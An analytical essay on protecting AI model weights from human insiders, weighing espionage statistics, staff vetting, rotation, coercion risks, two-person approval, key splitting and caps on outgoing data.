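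Even a single act can blur the line between volunteer and recruit. *New Zealand's Security Threat Environment*, the 2026 assessment by New Zealand's security intelligence service, describes deliberate, influenced and unwitting acts by insiders in the previous year. An employee who complains online about their company's secrecy and then gets a friendly message from a supposed journalist is partly a volunteer and partly a recruit. Isolation should leave fewer such people with something to give away, but a patient attacker could still look for one among the controllers.

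### Recruits seem to be rarer in commercial crime

Outsiders play a smaller part in ordinary workplace crime than in espionage. The Software Engineering Institute's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2019) covers about 1,100 American insiders who committed fraud, sabotage, theft of intellectual property or misuse of systems. Outsiders had recruited or induced 14% of them, and competitors 2.4%. If 14% of weight thieves were also recruits and the rest were volunteers, cutting access from 100 people to five would lower the total risk by about 82%.

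These figures are a weak guide to the theft of AI models. They combine trade secret theft with frauds that need no outside help, and most of the cases come from criminal courts, so they would miss employees who sold secrets to a competitor and whose companies chose to handle the matter privately, as some may. Still, the figures suggest that a developer worried mainly about dishonest employees has more to gain from isolation than one worried mainly about a foreign government.

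Data on the timing of commercial thefts support the same conclusion. An older article in Dark Reading, a security trade publication, reports that more than 70% of intellectual property thefts by insiders happen within 30 days of the insider announcing their resignation. Linwei Ding, who copied Google's files to a personal computer less than two weeks before resigning, came close to this pattern. If 15% of staff leave each year, a company with 100 readers faces this high-risk month 15 times a year. A company with five controllers faces it less than once a year on average, which is infrequent enough to prepare for.

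### The spies nobody caught

Herbig says there are undoubtedly more American spies than the 209 known ones. The unknown spies matter most if they differ from those who were caught, and there are reasons to think they do.

An insider who volunteers to spy usually has to find a buyer, and doing so carries a high risk of getting caught. Volunteers in Herbig's sample most commonly contacted a foreign embassy, although the FBI is widely known to watch the entrances of likely embassies and try to tap their telephones. A third of the people Jaros and colleagues studied had dealt with an undercover investigator or informant. In the 1980s, many young members of the military volunteered in order to make money, and most of them failed. An employee approached by a foreign service doesn't have to find a buyer, which is the riskiest step, and the service can teach them how to avoid attention.

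Of known spies, 58% volunteered, but the share among all spies depends on how often the authorities catch volunteers relative to recruits, which nobody knows. If they catch volunteers one and a half times as often, volunteers make up only about 48% of all spies, and the estimated benefit of isolation falls from 55% to about 46%. If they catch volunteers three times as often, the share is about 32% and the benefit about 30%.

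Recruits can stay hidden for a long time. Cuban intelligence recruited Marta Velazquez, a graduate student in Washington, in 1983, and she spent years in US government jobs while spying for Cuba. The FBI learned of this in 2002, when another spy talked, so a count of known spies in 2001 would have missed her. The US government did not make the charges public until 2013.

The same delay makes the decline in long spying careers hard to interpret. In Herbig's latest group, 18% of people spied for five years or more, compared with 37% in the earliest group. Better detection may explain the decline, but some skilled spies who began after 1990 may not have been caught by 2015.

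*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that even leading AI developers have acknowledged that their current security cannot defend against insiders who work with state intelligence services. NZSIS reports that foreign states are increasingly targeting insiders. So isolation does least to reduce the risk that companies are also least able to handle by other means, and that risk may be growing.

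### People influence one another

The formula for volunteers assumes that each person decides independently, but colleagues react to the same events and talk to each other. A single decision that angers staff, such as a military contract or a round of layoffs, could make many of them more likely to leak.

Suppose that p is 5% in one year out of ten, when staff are angry, and zero in the other nine. The average is still 0.5% a year. With 100 people, a theft is almost certain in the bad year and impossible in the others, so the average annual risk is about 9.9%. With five controllers it is about 2.3%. Isolation then reduces the risk by a factor of only four instead of 16, because the leakers in the large group all act in the same year, when one would have been enough.

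People also influence one another. Relatives or friends brought in 30 of the 87 recruits in Herbig's sample, and the proportion was higher after 1980. For example, Velazquez recruited Ana Montes, the Cuban spy whom RAND also cites, after befriending her at graduate school.

Employees who lose access to the weights may still pose a risk. Herbig identified 62 people who held no security clearance when they began spying, and 21 of them worked with an accomplice who had access to classified information. A researcher who can no longer read the weights may still be friends with someone who signs the enclave code. An outsider could recruit the researcher as a go-between, and the person who signs the code might trust a friend's request more than a stranger's.

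Such a theft needs two people to agree where one used to be enough, so it should still be less likely than a researcher copying a file. But the risk after isolation depends partly on how many employees know a controller well, and in a small company that could be nearly everyone.

### One betrayal may cost more than another

Every calculation so far treats all thefts as equally bad, but a corrupt controller might expose several models, including future ones, while a corrupt reader might expose only one.

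Suppose that a controller's betrayal does D times as much damage as a reader's, and that this was already true before isolation. The expected damage each year from 95 readers and five controllers is then proportional to 95p + 5pD. Isolation removes the first term. If it also makes each controller m times as likely to turn, the remaining damage is proportional to 5pmD. The two are equal when

m = 1 + 19/D.

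If D is 1, controllers can become up to 20 times as likely to turn before isolation stops helping. (The earlier figure was 19 because it counted two thefts in the same year as one.) If D is 10, the limit is 2.9. If isolation created the controllers' extra power, as it may for people who approve enclave measurements, the limit falls to 2.

A company could therefore have far fewer thefts after isolation and still expect to lose more. D depends on how long a corrupt controller could continue unnoticed and how many models one person's approval can expose. A company can reduce the number of models exposed by giving different models different keys and different approvers, even if it doesn't know how likely any of its controllers is to become corrupt.

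## Whether vetting, rotation and protection can secure a small group

A company that has cut the number of people who can copy its weights to five or ten still has to decide how far to trust them. It can vet them, move them to other work before anyone has time to recruit them, and protect them from threats. These measures cost much less for ten people than for 500. Governments and banks have used them for decades, mostly on larger groups, and their experience shows which insiders the measures tend to miss.

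### Vetting when spies are rare

The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, illustrated the main difficulty with vetting in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). They imagined an organisation that gives a fairly accurate lie detector test to 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. The examiners can set the pass mark to catch as many spies as possible or to fail as few honest employees as possible.

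| | Set to catch most spies | Set to spare honest employees |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Honest employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Honest employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |

The sensitive setting catches eight of the ten spies, but only about one in 200 of the people who fail is a spy. The cautious setting raises that share to about one in 20 but misses eight spies.

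The same arithmetic applies to any check that is sometimes wrong, including credit checks, interviews and software that flags unusual logins. Most private employers in the United States have to rely on checks like these because the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars them from giving their staff lie detector tests.

A failed test is no more informative in a small group than in a large one. If each of ten controllers is as likely to be a spy as any of the 10,000 employees, there is a 1% chance that the group contains one. At least one honest member would fail the sensitive test about 83% of the time, or 58% of the time in a group of five. A company that dismissed everyone who failed would typically lose one or two honest engineers out of ten and would hardly ever remove a spy.

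However, controllers may be more likely to be spies because they are better targets. Suppose an intelligence service concentrated on them until one in 20 was working for it. About one in five of those who failed the test would then be a spy, enough to justify a serious investigation. But someone who passed would still have a 1.2% chance of being a spy, more than ten times the chance for an untested employee in the original example.

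Wrongly failing an honest candidate also does little harm when a company is choosing controllers. To fill ten posts, it needs about 12 honest candidates, because roughly two will fail, and it can give those two other work without accusing them of anything. At the original rate of one spy in 1,000, appointing only people who pass would cut each controller's chance of being a spy to about one in 4,200. The screening is worthwhile if the company has 12 engineers who understand enclaves well enough to do the job.

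A failed test is much harder to act on once someone is in the post. If the company repeated the test every year and the errors were independent, 58% of honest controllers would fail at least once in five years.

A test also cannot detect problems that develop later. In most of the cases Jaros and colleagues studied, nothing suggested that the person took the job to steal, so a check before hiring would usually have had little to detect. Checks on serving employees can fail too. Bunn and Sagan (2014) point out in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* that Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed his lie detector tests.

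### The programme for nuclear weapons staff

RAND modelled the strictest tier of its SL4 insider programme on the Personnel Reliability Program, which the US military uses for people who work with nuclear weapons. According to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025), members must meet high standards of mental stability, technical competence and reliability. The programme also covers people who work on nuclear command and control systems, so it is broader than RAND's tier for people with "direct access to the weights". A policy administrator who never opens a weights file has a role similar to that of someone who maintains a launch system without handling warheads.

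*Sources of Human Instability in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1986) is the most detailed public account of how the programme works, but it is old. It describes an initial screening that included a background investigation, a security clearance, a medical evaluation, a review of personnel files and an interview about the job. Members then had to report anything that might impair their own performance or a colleague's. Those who were bereaved or taking certain medicines would generally leave nuclear duties temporarily.

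The programme removed a lot of people. Between 1975 and 1984 it had about 112,700 members on average, and the military disqualified 51,199, or roughly 4.5% a year. Abrams gives the reasons:

- drug abuse (33%)
- physical, mental or character problems (21%)
- convictions or contempt for the law (16%)
- poor attitude (13%)
- alcohol abuse (9%)
- negligence (8%)

None of these categories is disloyalty, although some of the people removed might have been easier to recruit or blackmail.

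At that rate, a company with ten controllers would remove one about every two years. The rate could be much lower for AI engineers than for young soldiers in the 1970s, but a company should still expect to lose a controller occasionally for reasons unrelated to spying. It would then need a trained replacement, which adds one more person who knows how to misuse the system.

So many removals may mean that supervisors caught problems early, or that the initial screening let too many unsuitable people in. Abrams leaned towards the second view but found no independent evaluation that could settle the question. At the time, doctors could approve a candidate from medical records alone, although mental health clinics kept separate files. The programme also did not regularly review people already in it and relied on supervisors and colleagues to notice trouble.

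The programme's worst known failure was one of its members, John Walker, a US Navy petty officer and communications specialist with a high-level clearance, who led a ring that sold classified documents to the Soviet Union from 1968 onwards. Other failures happened because commanders ignored what they knew. In 1969 an Air Force major admitted keeping three men on nuclear security duty after learning that they had dangerous psychiatric problems, because his unit was short of staff. One of them had allegedly lost control while holding a loaded carbine. At an Army missile site, a company commander ignored a request for a drug detection programme for three months, knowing that anyone it caught would be hard to replace.

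A company with ten controllers would face stronger pressure of the same kind. It can watch ten people closely, but if it suspends two of them, it may be unable to ship a security update. A manager who depends on a controller has a reason to explain away their worrying behaviour.

### Warnings that nobody acted on

Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, who study nuclear security, collected insider failures from armies, banks, intelligence agencies and nuclear sites. In several cases, colleagues had seen many warning signs. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems in critical infrastructure, which found that 97% had worried a supervisor or colleague beforehand. The study's figure covers only saboteurs, and many other employees must have worried their colleagues without doing anything wrong. Still, it suggests that colleagues often have useful information that never reaches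 anyone who can act on it.

Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, had defended suicide bombing to colleagues for years before he killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009. His performance reviews were all positive. Removing an officer was slow and troublesome, the Army needed psychiatrists, and some colleagues feared that disciplining a Muslim officer would look discriminatory. Hasan was also about to transfer to another base, so his colleagues could expect the problem to leave with him. Two FBI-led offices knew that he was writing to a foreign extremist, but each thought the other was monitoring the messages.

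A controller's colleagues would face some of the same incentives. Skilled enclave engineers are scarce, so reporting one could delay a product. The security, personnel and legal departments might each hold part of the evidence without seeing the rest. Thiergart and colleagues want those departments and physical security staff to run the insider programme together, and to suspend access when signs of risk appear.

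Managers can also trust people because they like them, which Bunn and Sagan call the "halo effect". This is a particular danger in a group of ten, where whoever reviews a controller's behaviour may be an old friend. An outsider would be more impartial but would understand less of the work. Abrams faced a similar choice and recommended outside psychiatrists, because commanders under the same stress as their subordinates might misjudge them.

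Controllers may also know how the company watches them. Robert Hanssen worked in FBI counterintelligence while spying for Moscow, searched the bureau's database for his own name to see whether anyone was investigating him, and avoided jobs that would have required a polygraph. Someone who administers key releases could similarly check whether they were under suspicion if they could read the security team's alerts about those releases. A company can prevent this by sending the alerts to people who have no part in the releases, but it then has to vet those people too.

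### What a private company can check

The SL5 Task Force's draft standard is the most detailed public plan for vetting AI company staff. Employees in all five of its tiers would fill in a "Private SF-86", named after the form on which applicants for US security clearances disclose their past. In the top two tiers, the company would also interview the employee and their references. The company would repeat the screening every 18 months in the lowest tier and every 13 months in the highest, as well as when someone moved to a more sensitive job or when monitoring raised a concern.

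Thiergart and colleagues propose obligations that grow with each tier. People in the middle tier would report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Those in the next tier would also give notice of travel, and those in the top tier would accept restrictions after leaving the company. These restrictions matter for controllers, who will still know how the key release system works after they leave.

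RAND suggests more frequent screening at a lower security level, about every six months at SL3. If an employee became disloyal at a random moment, the next check would be three months away on average under RAND's schedule and six and a half months in the draft's top tier. Neither schedule is fast enough to prevent a theft. Ali Alzabarah was extracting Twitter users' records within a week of returning from his meeting with a Saudi official, and leaking a decryption key could take minutes. Repeat screening is better suited to detecting slow changes, such as growing debt. The draft relies on continuous monitoring to cover the time between checks.

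Initial vetting is more useful if the company finishes it before granting access. In 1988 GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had let some new staff start work on waivers before their background investigations were complete. About 10% of those hired this way since 1983 left after the investigations found drug, financial or other serious personal problems. An AI company in a hurry might be tempted to do the same. Thiergart and colleagues allow provisional access with extra safeguards, but a company appoints so few controllers that it could refuse them provisional access.

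Thiergart and colleagues describe their scheme as the closest feasible private equivalent of government clearance, but they also call private vetting "inherently limited". A company cannot search intelligence files to find out whether a candidate's business partner works for a foreign intelligence service. A candidate who lies on a company's form also usually risks only the job, whereas lying on the SF-86, the government's clearance questionnaire, is a federal crime.

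An undated, unofficially hosted version of the same rule, the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, adds a second route, in which the government would investigate and approve staff itself under a formal partnership. The task force expects this route to give the strongest assurance, but it may need new legislation. The private tiers would remain for companies without a partnership. Both routes are still under development.

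A company can't start government vetting alone. In RAND's guide to the US system, the first step includes sponsorship for a clearance where the job requires one. Companies normally get that sponsorship through classified government work. Clearance would also give the government a say in who controls a private company's most valuable asset, and could exclude foreign engineers whom the company trusts. It doesn't guarantee loyalty either, since many of the spies Herbig studied held a clearance when they began spying.

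*Personnel Screening* describes this vetting as needed by people with unescorted access to "Weight Enclaves", the isolated areas that hold the weights. But an engineer who writes an enclave's code elsewhere might never enter it, so the March draft's broader tiers fit controllers better.

Employment law limits what a private company can ask when it vets staff and what it may do with the answers. In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act generally forbids medical questions before a job offer. Between the offer and the first day of work, an employer may ask them if it asks everyone entering the same kind of job. After that, the questions must relate to the job and serve a business need. A company could therefore copy the nuclear programme's psychological checks more easily for a new hire than for an engineer already on its staff. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer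 must get a candidate's written permission before buying a background report, and must let the candidate see the report before rejecting them because of it.

Rules against discrimination pose a harder problem. A company might worry that a hostile government could threaten a controller's relatives, but US federal law generally forbids it to reject people because of their national origin. The law also restricts discrimination by citizenship, unless another law or a government contract requires it. The company can ask every controller to report foreign contacts and threats, and can offer help to those with relatives at risk. Excluding everyone from a particular country would probably be illegal, and would reject many honest engineers to avoid a few dishonest ones, much as the sensitive polygraph setting does. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, data protection law restricts the use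 of criminal records and requires monitoring to be proportionate.

### The strain of being watched

Heavy monitoring can create the resentment it is meant to detect. Bunn and Sagan report that 92% of the computer sabotage cases followed a bad event at work, such as a demotion, a transfer or a dispute with the employer. Losing access because of a false alarm is the same kind of event for a controller. Jaros and colleagues also linked some thefts to setbacks that included the loss of a clearance.

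The work itself may add to the strain. Abrams described missile crews and submariners who suffered from isolation, boredom and long separation from their families. A controller goes home in the evening, but may find it dull to approve only a handful of software changes a year, and would face restrictions on travel and friendships outside work. Ambitious engineers may not want to stay in the post for long. If the best candidates turn it down, the company has to vet a weaker group.

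People who get too many false alarms may also stop checking them. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at Y-12, a nuclear weapons site in Tennessee, and hammered on the wall of a building that stored bomb-grade uranium. They set off several detectors, but a new system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards had apparently tired of checking them. If software that monitors ten controllers raises an alert every day, the security team may likewise stop checking and miss a real one.

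Pay and respect can offset some of this. Bunn and Sagan recommend complaint procedures that lead to visible results, praise for good work and action against bullying managers, none of which costs much. INSA (2020) argues that an insider programme should help employees through difficult times as well as look for "bad actors". A controller might, for example, get a confidential loan to pay off a debt, or paid leave during a divorce. Such help would cost little for ten people and would remove problems that a recruiter could exploit.

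The nuclear programme's temporary removals are a useful model. If stepping aside for a month is routine and has no effect on pay or promotion, a controller has less reason to hide a problem, and a manager needs less evidence before suggesting a temporary removal. Such removals only work if the company can spare the person.

### Moving people on

Rotation gives a recruiter less time with each controller. A successor may also notice an odd permission or an unexplained exception that the previous controller had concealed. But rotation also gives more people the power and the knowledge to abuse it, and the company keeps replacing experienced staff with beginners.

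The best-known experimental evidence that rotation reduces corruption is economist Klaus Abbink's *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy* (2004), which compared pairs of bribers and officials who stayed together with pairs who changed every round. Abbink's 1999 working paper, *Staff Rotation*, gives the design in detail.

Students in Bonn played 30 rounds for money, half of them as firms and half as public officials. The instructions never mentioned bribery. In each round:

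1. The firm could offer the official up to nine talers, the game's currency. Making an offer cost it two talers.
2. The official accepted or refused. The experimenters tripled an accepted bribe, and there was a 0.3% chance that both players would be thrown out and lose everything they had earned.
3. The official then chose between two decisions. The corrupt one earned the firm 20 talers more, cost the official six and took three from each of the 16 other people in the session.

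A bribed official did not have to return the favour. In fixed pairs, a firm could reward a helpful official with another bribe in the next round. When the pairs changed at random, neither side could count on meeting the other again.

The average bribe offer was about 44% lower in changing pairs than in fixed ones (1.65 talers compared with 2.93). Officials made the corrupt choice in 14.3% of rounds in changing pairs and 43.3% in fixed ones. Officials in changing pairs received fewer bribes and were also less likely to do what the firm wanted after receiving one.

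Later experiments broadly agree about how rotation affects officials, but less about how it affects bribers. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, officials in both countries returned the favour less often when they faced strangers, and German firms offered fewer and smaller bribes. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) studied officials who had committed to returning the favour. Rotation did not reduce the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer of them and made fewer corrupt decisions.

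These results apply best to a state that wants a continuing supply of new models, because it needs a long relationship with a controller it can rely on. They apply poorly to a thief who wants one model once. Even with changing pairs, Abbink's officials made the corrupt choice in about one round in seven, and a company loses its weights after a single such choice. Abbink also points out that bribery has influenced the choice of Olympic host cities, although bidding cities and the committee members who vote on them rarely deal with each other again. The stakes in the experiment were also tiny, since participants earned about 36 Deutschmarks (18 euros) on average and nobody threatened their families.

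Slow rotation could make a single theft more likely than no rotation would. Suppose a company has five controllers, and one employee in 20 would give in to a recruiter who had six months to work on them. If the same five people stay for ten years, there is a 23% chance that at least one of them is vulnerable. With one-year terms, 50 people hold the posts over the decade, and that chance rises to 92%. A one-year term is still twice as long as the recruiter needs, but a term shorter than six months would not give the recruiter enough time.

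The example understates the benefit of rotation because it assumes that a recruiter can identify and approach every new controller, and that people who stay for ten years never become more vulnerable. But rotation can be too slow. The attackers who robbed Bybit needed less than three weeks after deceiving the developer at Safe, and a company can't train an enclave engineer and move them on in that time.

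Rotating duties within a stable group is more practical. A company could train ten people to approve releases and choose at random, on the day, who handles each one. The group stays at ten, its members keep their expertise, and a recruiter who has won one of them over can't be sure when that person will be on duty. Thiergart and colleagues reproduce advice from the US standards agency NIST to consider rotating the people who share approval duties, to make collusion harder.

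A random roster protects much less against the people who write the code. A hidden flaw remains in the enclave after its author moves to another team, and years later the author can still tell an outsider how to exploit it. Rotation helps only if the new engineer reads the old code carefully enough to find the flaw, so the company has to give them time to do that. It also has to cancel the old engineer's permissions, since a forgotten permission helped attackers rob Ronin.

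Length of service is a poor guide to whether someone can be trusted. Two bodyguards killed the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi in 1984. One was a long-standing favourite, and the other had only recently joined the unit.

### When an honest controller gives in

Vetting looks for people who might be willing to betray the company, so it can miss those who would do so only under coercion. In 2004 thieves took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland after kidnapping the families of two managers. Bunn and Sagan observe that no background check can stop someone from acting to protect their family, and cite a study of major crimes that found such coercion often succeeds. Herbig's sample suggests that coercion is rare in espionage, but attackers may find it more attractive when only a few people can supply what they want and all of them are well paid and carefully vetted.

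RAND calls for "proactive protection of executives and individuals handling sensitive materials", but only at SL5. That seems late, since criminals can kidnap a family without state backing. RAND's experts thought capable criminal groups would probably succeed in recruiting an insider through bribery or extortion, and SL3 is supposed to stop those groups. Guarding a whole research staff at home would be far too expensive, but a company could afford alarms, secure transport and an emergency contact for ten controllers and their families. The company could do much less for a parent or sibling who lives under the government making the threat.

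Many approaches start more gently, and the company can intervene if the controller reports them. At SL4, RAND expects staff to report suspected incidents, but the rule will fail if reporting puts them in danger. A recruiter's threat to expose a controller's minor breach loses its force when the controller knows that confessing will not cost them their job. A company could promise not to punish minor breaches that a controller reports promptly, while still removing their access during an investigation. The Northern Bank case shows why people might doubt such a promise, because prosecutors later charged one of the two managers with helping the thieves, though a court acquitted him.

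RAND also lists occasional integrity tests at SL4, which could include staged approaches by someone posing as a recruiter. Staff may resent these tests, especially if failing one ends a career. But a controller who knows that the company runs them can't be sure an offer is genuine, and so has a good reason to report it. There is some support for this idea in *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws*, an experiment with 2,506 people in nine countries. Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues (2026) found that bribery fell substantially when a monitor who might detect and report it was present, and they attribute the fall to people expecting the monitor to expose them.

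Keeping controllers' identities private makes all these approaches harder. A company can give them ordinary job titles, ask them not to describe their role on LinkedIn and send other people to speak at conferences. Colleagues and anyone who steals the staff directory will still know who they are, so secrecy mainly slows outsiders who have no source inside the company. Secrecy also conflicts with the openness that lets outsiders check an enclave's code. The company can partly solve this by publishing each change under a fixed pseudonym and letting a confidential auditor confirm that the author and the reviewer are different people.

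A company can also make a threat less useful by limiting what the victim can deliver quickly. At SL4, RAND wants a delay before changes to sensitive code take effect. If a malicious release took a week to reach the servers, kidnappers would have to hold a family that long without anyone noticing, and the controller could raise the alarm as soon as the family was safe. The Northern Bank instead required two managers to open its vault together, so the thieves took two families hostage.

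## Whether control can be split so that no single person is worth recruiting

The two-manager rule did not prevent the Northern Bank robbery, but it meant the thieves needed more people and had more chances to get caught. Dividing control over model weights should make recruitment harder in the same way. If no controller can steal the weights alone, an intelligence service has to recruit two, and either might report the approach.

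Requiring two people to approve an action helps only if the second person checks the first one's work, which people often fail to do. A company can also add physical limits, such as a slow network connection, that restrict how much data can leave the building even when both approvers are corrupt.

### Ways to divide control

From SL3 upwards, RAND recommends that at least two people approve any update to sensitive code, and stresses that nobody should be able to bypass this rule. An engineer might bypass it by using a command that forces a change through, editing the files directly, or exploiting a bug in the approval system. If a company requires two approvals but lets one administrator edit the code directly, that administrator can still change it alone.

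A company can split the work among separate teams, so that one writes the enclave code, another builds and signs it, and a third decides which measurements go into the key release policy. No team can then put a malicious version into service alone, provided the signers and policy administrators examine the release themselves. If they only confirm that the previous team approved it, the team that writes the code keeps most of its power. Protecting the code is not enough, because a policy administrator can release the key without changing any code.

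Software can enforce some of this separation. *A CA Built for the Threat Model We Actually Have*, a practitioner's post on the blog Unmitigated Risk, describes a design for certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites' identities. One enclave decides whether a request meets the rules. Another holds the signing key and checks the first enclave's attestation and the evidence for its decision before signing. An AI developer could divide its key management system similarly. People would still write both programs and maintain the lists of approved versions, so these jobs would have to go to different people.

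A company can also divide a key among several people. Thiergart and colleagues suggest this as one way to enforce two-person approval for operations on the weights. In a two-of-five scheme, the key is a number. A computer chooses a straight line that crosses the vertical axis of a graph at that height, then gives each of five people a different point on the line. Any two points determine the line and reveal the key, but one point alone reveals nothing because lines through it can cross the axis at any height. Real schemes use a finite set of numbers, but the principle is the same.

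Gathering two people every time a server restarts would be impractical. It makes more sense to split the key that signs new code or policy changes, and let enclaves running approved code fetch the decryption key automatically. But splitting the signing key won't prevent a leak if the key holders approve code that sends the decryption key out.

At SL4, RAND also recommends a delay of at least 24 hours between proposing a change to the code that handles the weights and putting it into effect. This gives other people time to see the change and block it. It also stops an attacker who has taken over two employees' computers from proposing and approving a change overnight. If the two approvers are corrupt, the delay helps only if a third person checks the change. RAND also wants hardware to prevent anyone from editing the monitoring logs, for example a one-way link that sends them to a separate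 network, so that corrupt controllers could not erase the evidence.

Account recovery can undo split control. Most organisations have a way to restore access for someone who loses a password or security key, and whoever runs it may be able to impersonate anyone. Splitting a key among five people achieves little if one administrator can reissue all five parts. At SL5, RAND therefore allows no recovery route for any key that protects the weights, which means a company that loses the key also loses the data permanently.

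### How much a second person helps

Suppose again that a company has five controllers, each with a 0.5% chance of turning in a given year. If any one of them can steal the weights, the total risk is about 2.5%. If any two have to act together, and each decides independently, the risk is

1 − (1 − p)^5 − 5p(1 − p)^4.

If each controller has a 0.5% chance of turning, the risk is about 0.025%, or 1 in 4,000. That chance would have to rise to about 26% for the risk to reach 39%, its level when 100 people could copy the weights. When controllers could act alone, a 9.5% chance of each one turning was enough.

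Splitting control also helps against recruitment. An outsider who approaches all five controllers, with a 2% chance of success with each, has a 9.6% chance of recruiting at least one but a 0.4% chance of recruiting at least two. The second figure may be too low, because the first recruit can tell the outsider which colleague is in debt or angry with the company.

These results depend on the second approval being a real, independent check. The table shows what happens when it isn't, using the same 0.5% chance for each controller and for the manager in the last row.

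| How approval works | Chance of a theft in a year |
|---|---|
| One controller can act alone | 2.5% |
| Two must act together, and they decide independently | 0.025% |
| As above, but an honest reviewer misses one malicious change in ten | 0.27% |
| As above, but an honest reviewer misses half of malicious changes | 1.2% |
| Two independent controllers, but one manager can make any two approve | 0.52% |

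With these figures, two controllers are much less likely to conspire than one is to get a malicious change past an honest colleague. If reviewers miss one malicious change in ten, a theft is about 11 times as likely as with perfect review. The table is based on a corrupt author trying only once. An author who disguises each attempt as an ordinary programming error could try again after a reviewer catches it. With a 10% chance of success each time, five attempts would give a 41% chance that at least one succeeds.

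### When two approvals amount to one

Reviewers approve changes without reading them properly because the change is long, the author is good at the job, or the product team is waiting. Friendship makes this worse, and in a group of five controllers most people will know each other well. A shared manager can pressure both the author and the reviewer, perhaps without knowing that the change is malicious.

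Honest, careful approvers can also all make the same mistake. Bybit's signers all relied on software that showed them the same false transfer, and Ronin's attackers got five nominally separate signatures by breaking into one company. Two engineers who read code through the same review tool could likewise both approve a change that the tool didn't show them.

Thiergart and colleagues guard against shared flaws in network equipment by requiring two encryption devices from different suppliers, in series, on each link between sites. A company could similarly have its approvers report to different managers and use different review software, and one approver could compile the code independently to check that the result matches the signed image. This would complicate the process, which can itself lead to mistakes.

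Adding approvers is a less reliable remedy. Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards can make a nuclear site less secure. Each guard is another possible insider. Guards may also become less vigilant because they expect others to catch what they miss, and managers who feel safer may take more risks.

Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of malicious changes when they know nobody else will check them. The company then adds a second reviewer, and because each relies on the other, each catches only 50%. Together they catch 75%, which is less than the single reviewer caught alone.

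Sagan's point about extra insiders doesn't apply in the same way to a third person whose consent is always required, because that person can't release anything alone, whereas an armed guard can do harm without anyone's consent. But a company does add risk if it enlarges a pool in which any two people can approve a release. Going from five controllers to ten raises the chance that at least two turn in a year from 0.025% to 0.11%.

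A company can test its reviewers by occasionally submitting a deliberately flawed change and seeing whether they catch it. It can also give the two reviewers different tasks, so that neither can assume the other has done the job. One might trace every route by which the program can send data out while the other checks how it handles keys. Choosing reviewers at random on the day of the review would make it harder for a corrupt author to count on a friend. At SL4, RAND calls for further approval before one person, or even two together, can enter the area that holds the weights.

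### A limit on how fast the weights can leave

Code review is meant to keep malicious code out of the enclave, but a limit on outgoing data can still help if that code gets in, because model weights are so large. At SL4, RAND calls for hardware, such as a low-capacity cable, that restricts how much data can leave the protected environment. It suggests an annual limit of perhaps 5% of the size of the weights, though it says choosing the figure needs more research.

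If a 2 TB model stores each weight in 16 bits, a limit of 5% a year lets 100 GB leave annually, so copying the whole model would take 20 years. But a thief could round each weight to 4 bits, which shrinks the model to 0.5 TB and still leaves it working fairly well, and copying that version would take five years.

RAND warns that thieves may need even less. Many large models consist of parts that work on different inputs, and a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. Thieves may also find better ways to compress a model. RAND therefore advises setting limits as if the model were at least ten times smaller. It gives this advice for the output-limited servers that researchers use at SL3, but the same reasoning applies to the stricter SL4 cap. For the 2 TB model, the cap would then be 5% of 0.2 TB, or 10 GB a year.

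| What the thief needs | Time at 100 GB a year | Time at 10 GB a year |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights at full precision (2 TB) | 20 years | 200 years |
| A 4-bit copy (0.5 TB) | 5 years | 50 years |
| A copy ten times smaller than the original (0.2 TB) | 2 years | 20 years |
| A quarter of the 4-bit copy (0.125 TB) | 15 months | 12.5 years |

Even slowing the theft to two years is useful, because the company has more time to notice the leak and the model will probably be out of date before the thief has all of it. Two corrupt controllers who could once have delivered a model in an afternoon would have to keep their malicious code running for the full two years.

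The cap doesn't help if the thief already has an encrypted copy of the weights from elsewhere, because the decryption key is so small that the thief can get it out almost instantly.

The number of protected environments matters too. RAND says that a protected environment may be a single device or a whole data centre, and its cap seems to apply to each one separately. Suppose a company runs the model on 1,000 servers and allows each to send out 100 GB a year. Every server runs the same enclave code, so a malicious version could send a different part of the model from each one, and the 4-bit copy would leave in less than two days. To prevent this, the company has to apply the cap to all its servers combined.

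A strict cap on the whole fleet's output would be very hard for a commercial service to operate under. A cap of 100 GB a year allows about 3,200 bytes a second. If a token of text takes roughly four bytes, that is around 800 tokens a second for all customers combined, which a few dozen people reading answers could use up. RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about output limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, and others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. They may have been picturing different uses of the model.

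Thiergart and colleagues consider an easier case, a company that uses its best models mainly for its own research. The company could remove the model's intermediate reasoning before sending an answer out, or export only a plan for an experiment and have a less capable model carry it out elsewhere. They say the cap works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs the company needs, but they don't specify the exact limit.

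### Who can lift the cap

A cap enforced in the enclave code would not protect against the people who write that code. If the cable itself is limited, somebody has to enter a guarded building and change the equipment to raise the cap. RAND also wants all outside connections at SL4 to go through simple, specialised hardware that cannot run arbitrary programs. Some of the chips it suggests can be reconfigured after manufacture, so the company has to control who can reconfigure them. Others have a fixed design and cannot be reconfigured, but the company would have to replace them to change how the connection works.

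The people who control this equipment are in practice also controllers, although they may work for a data centre operator and never see the enclave code. If they are independent of the code signers, a thief who wants the weights quickly must corrupt two code approvers and at least one person in a different department. If the head of infrastructure manages both groups, one person may again be able to remove both obstacles.

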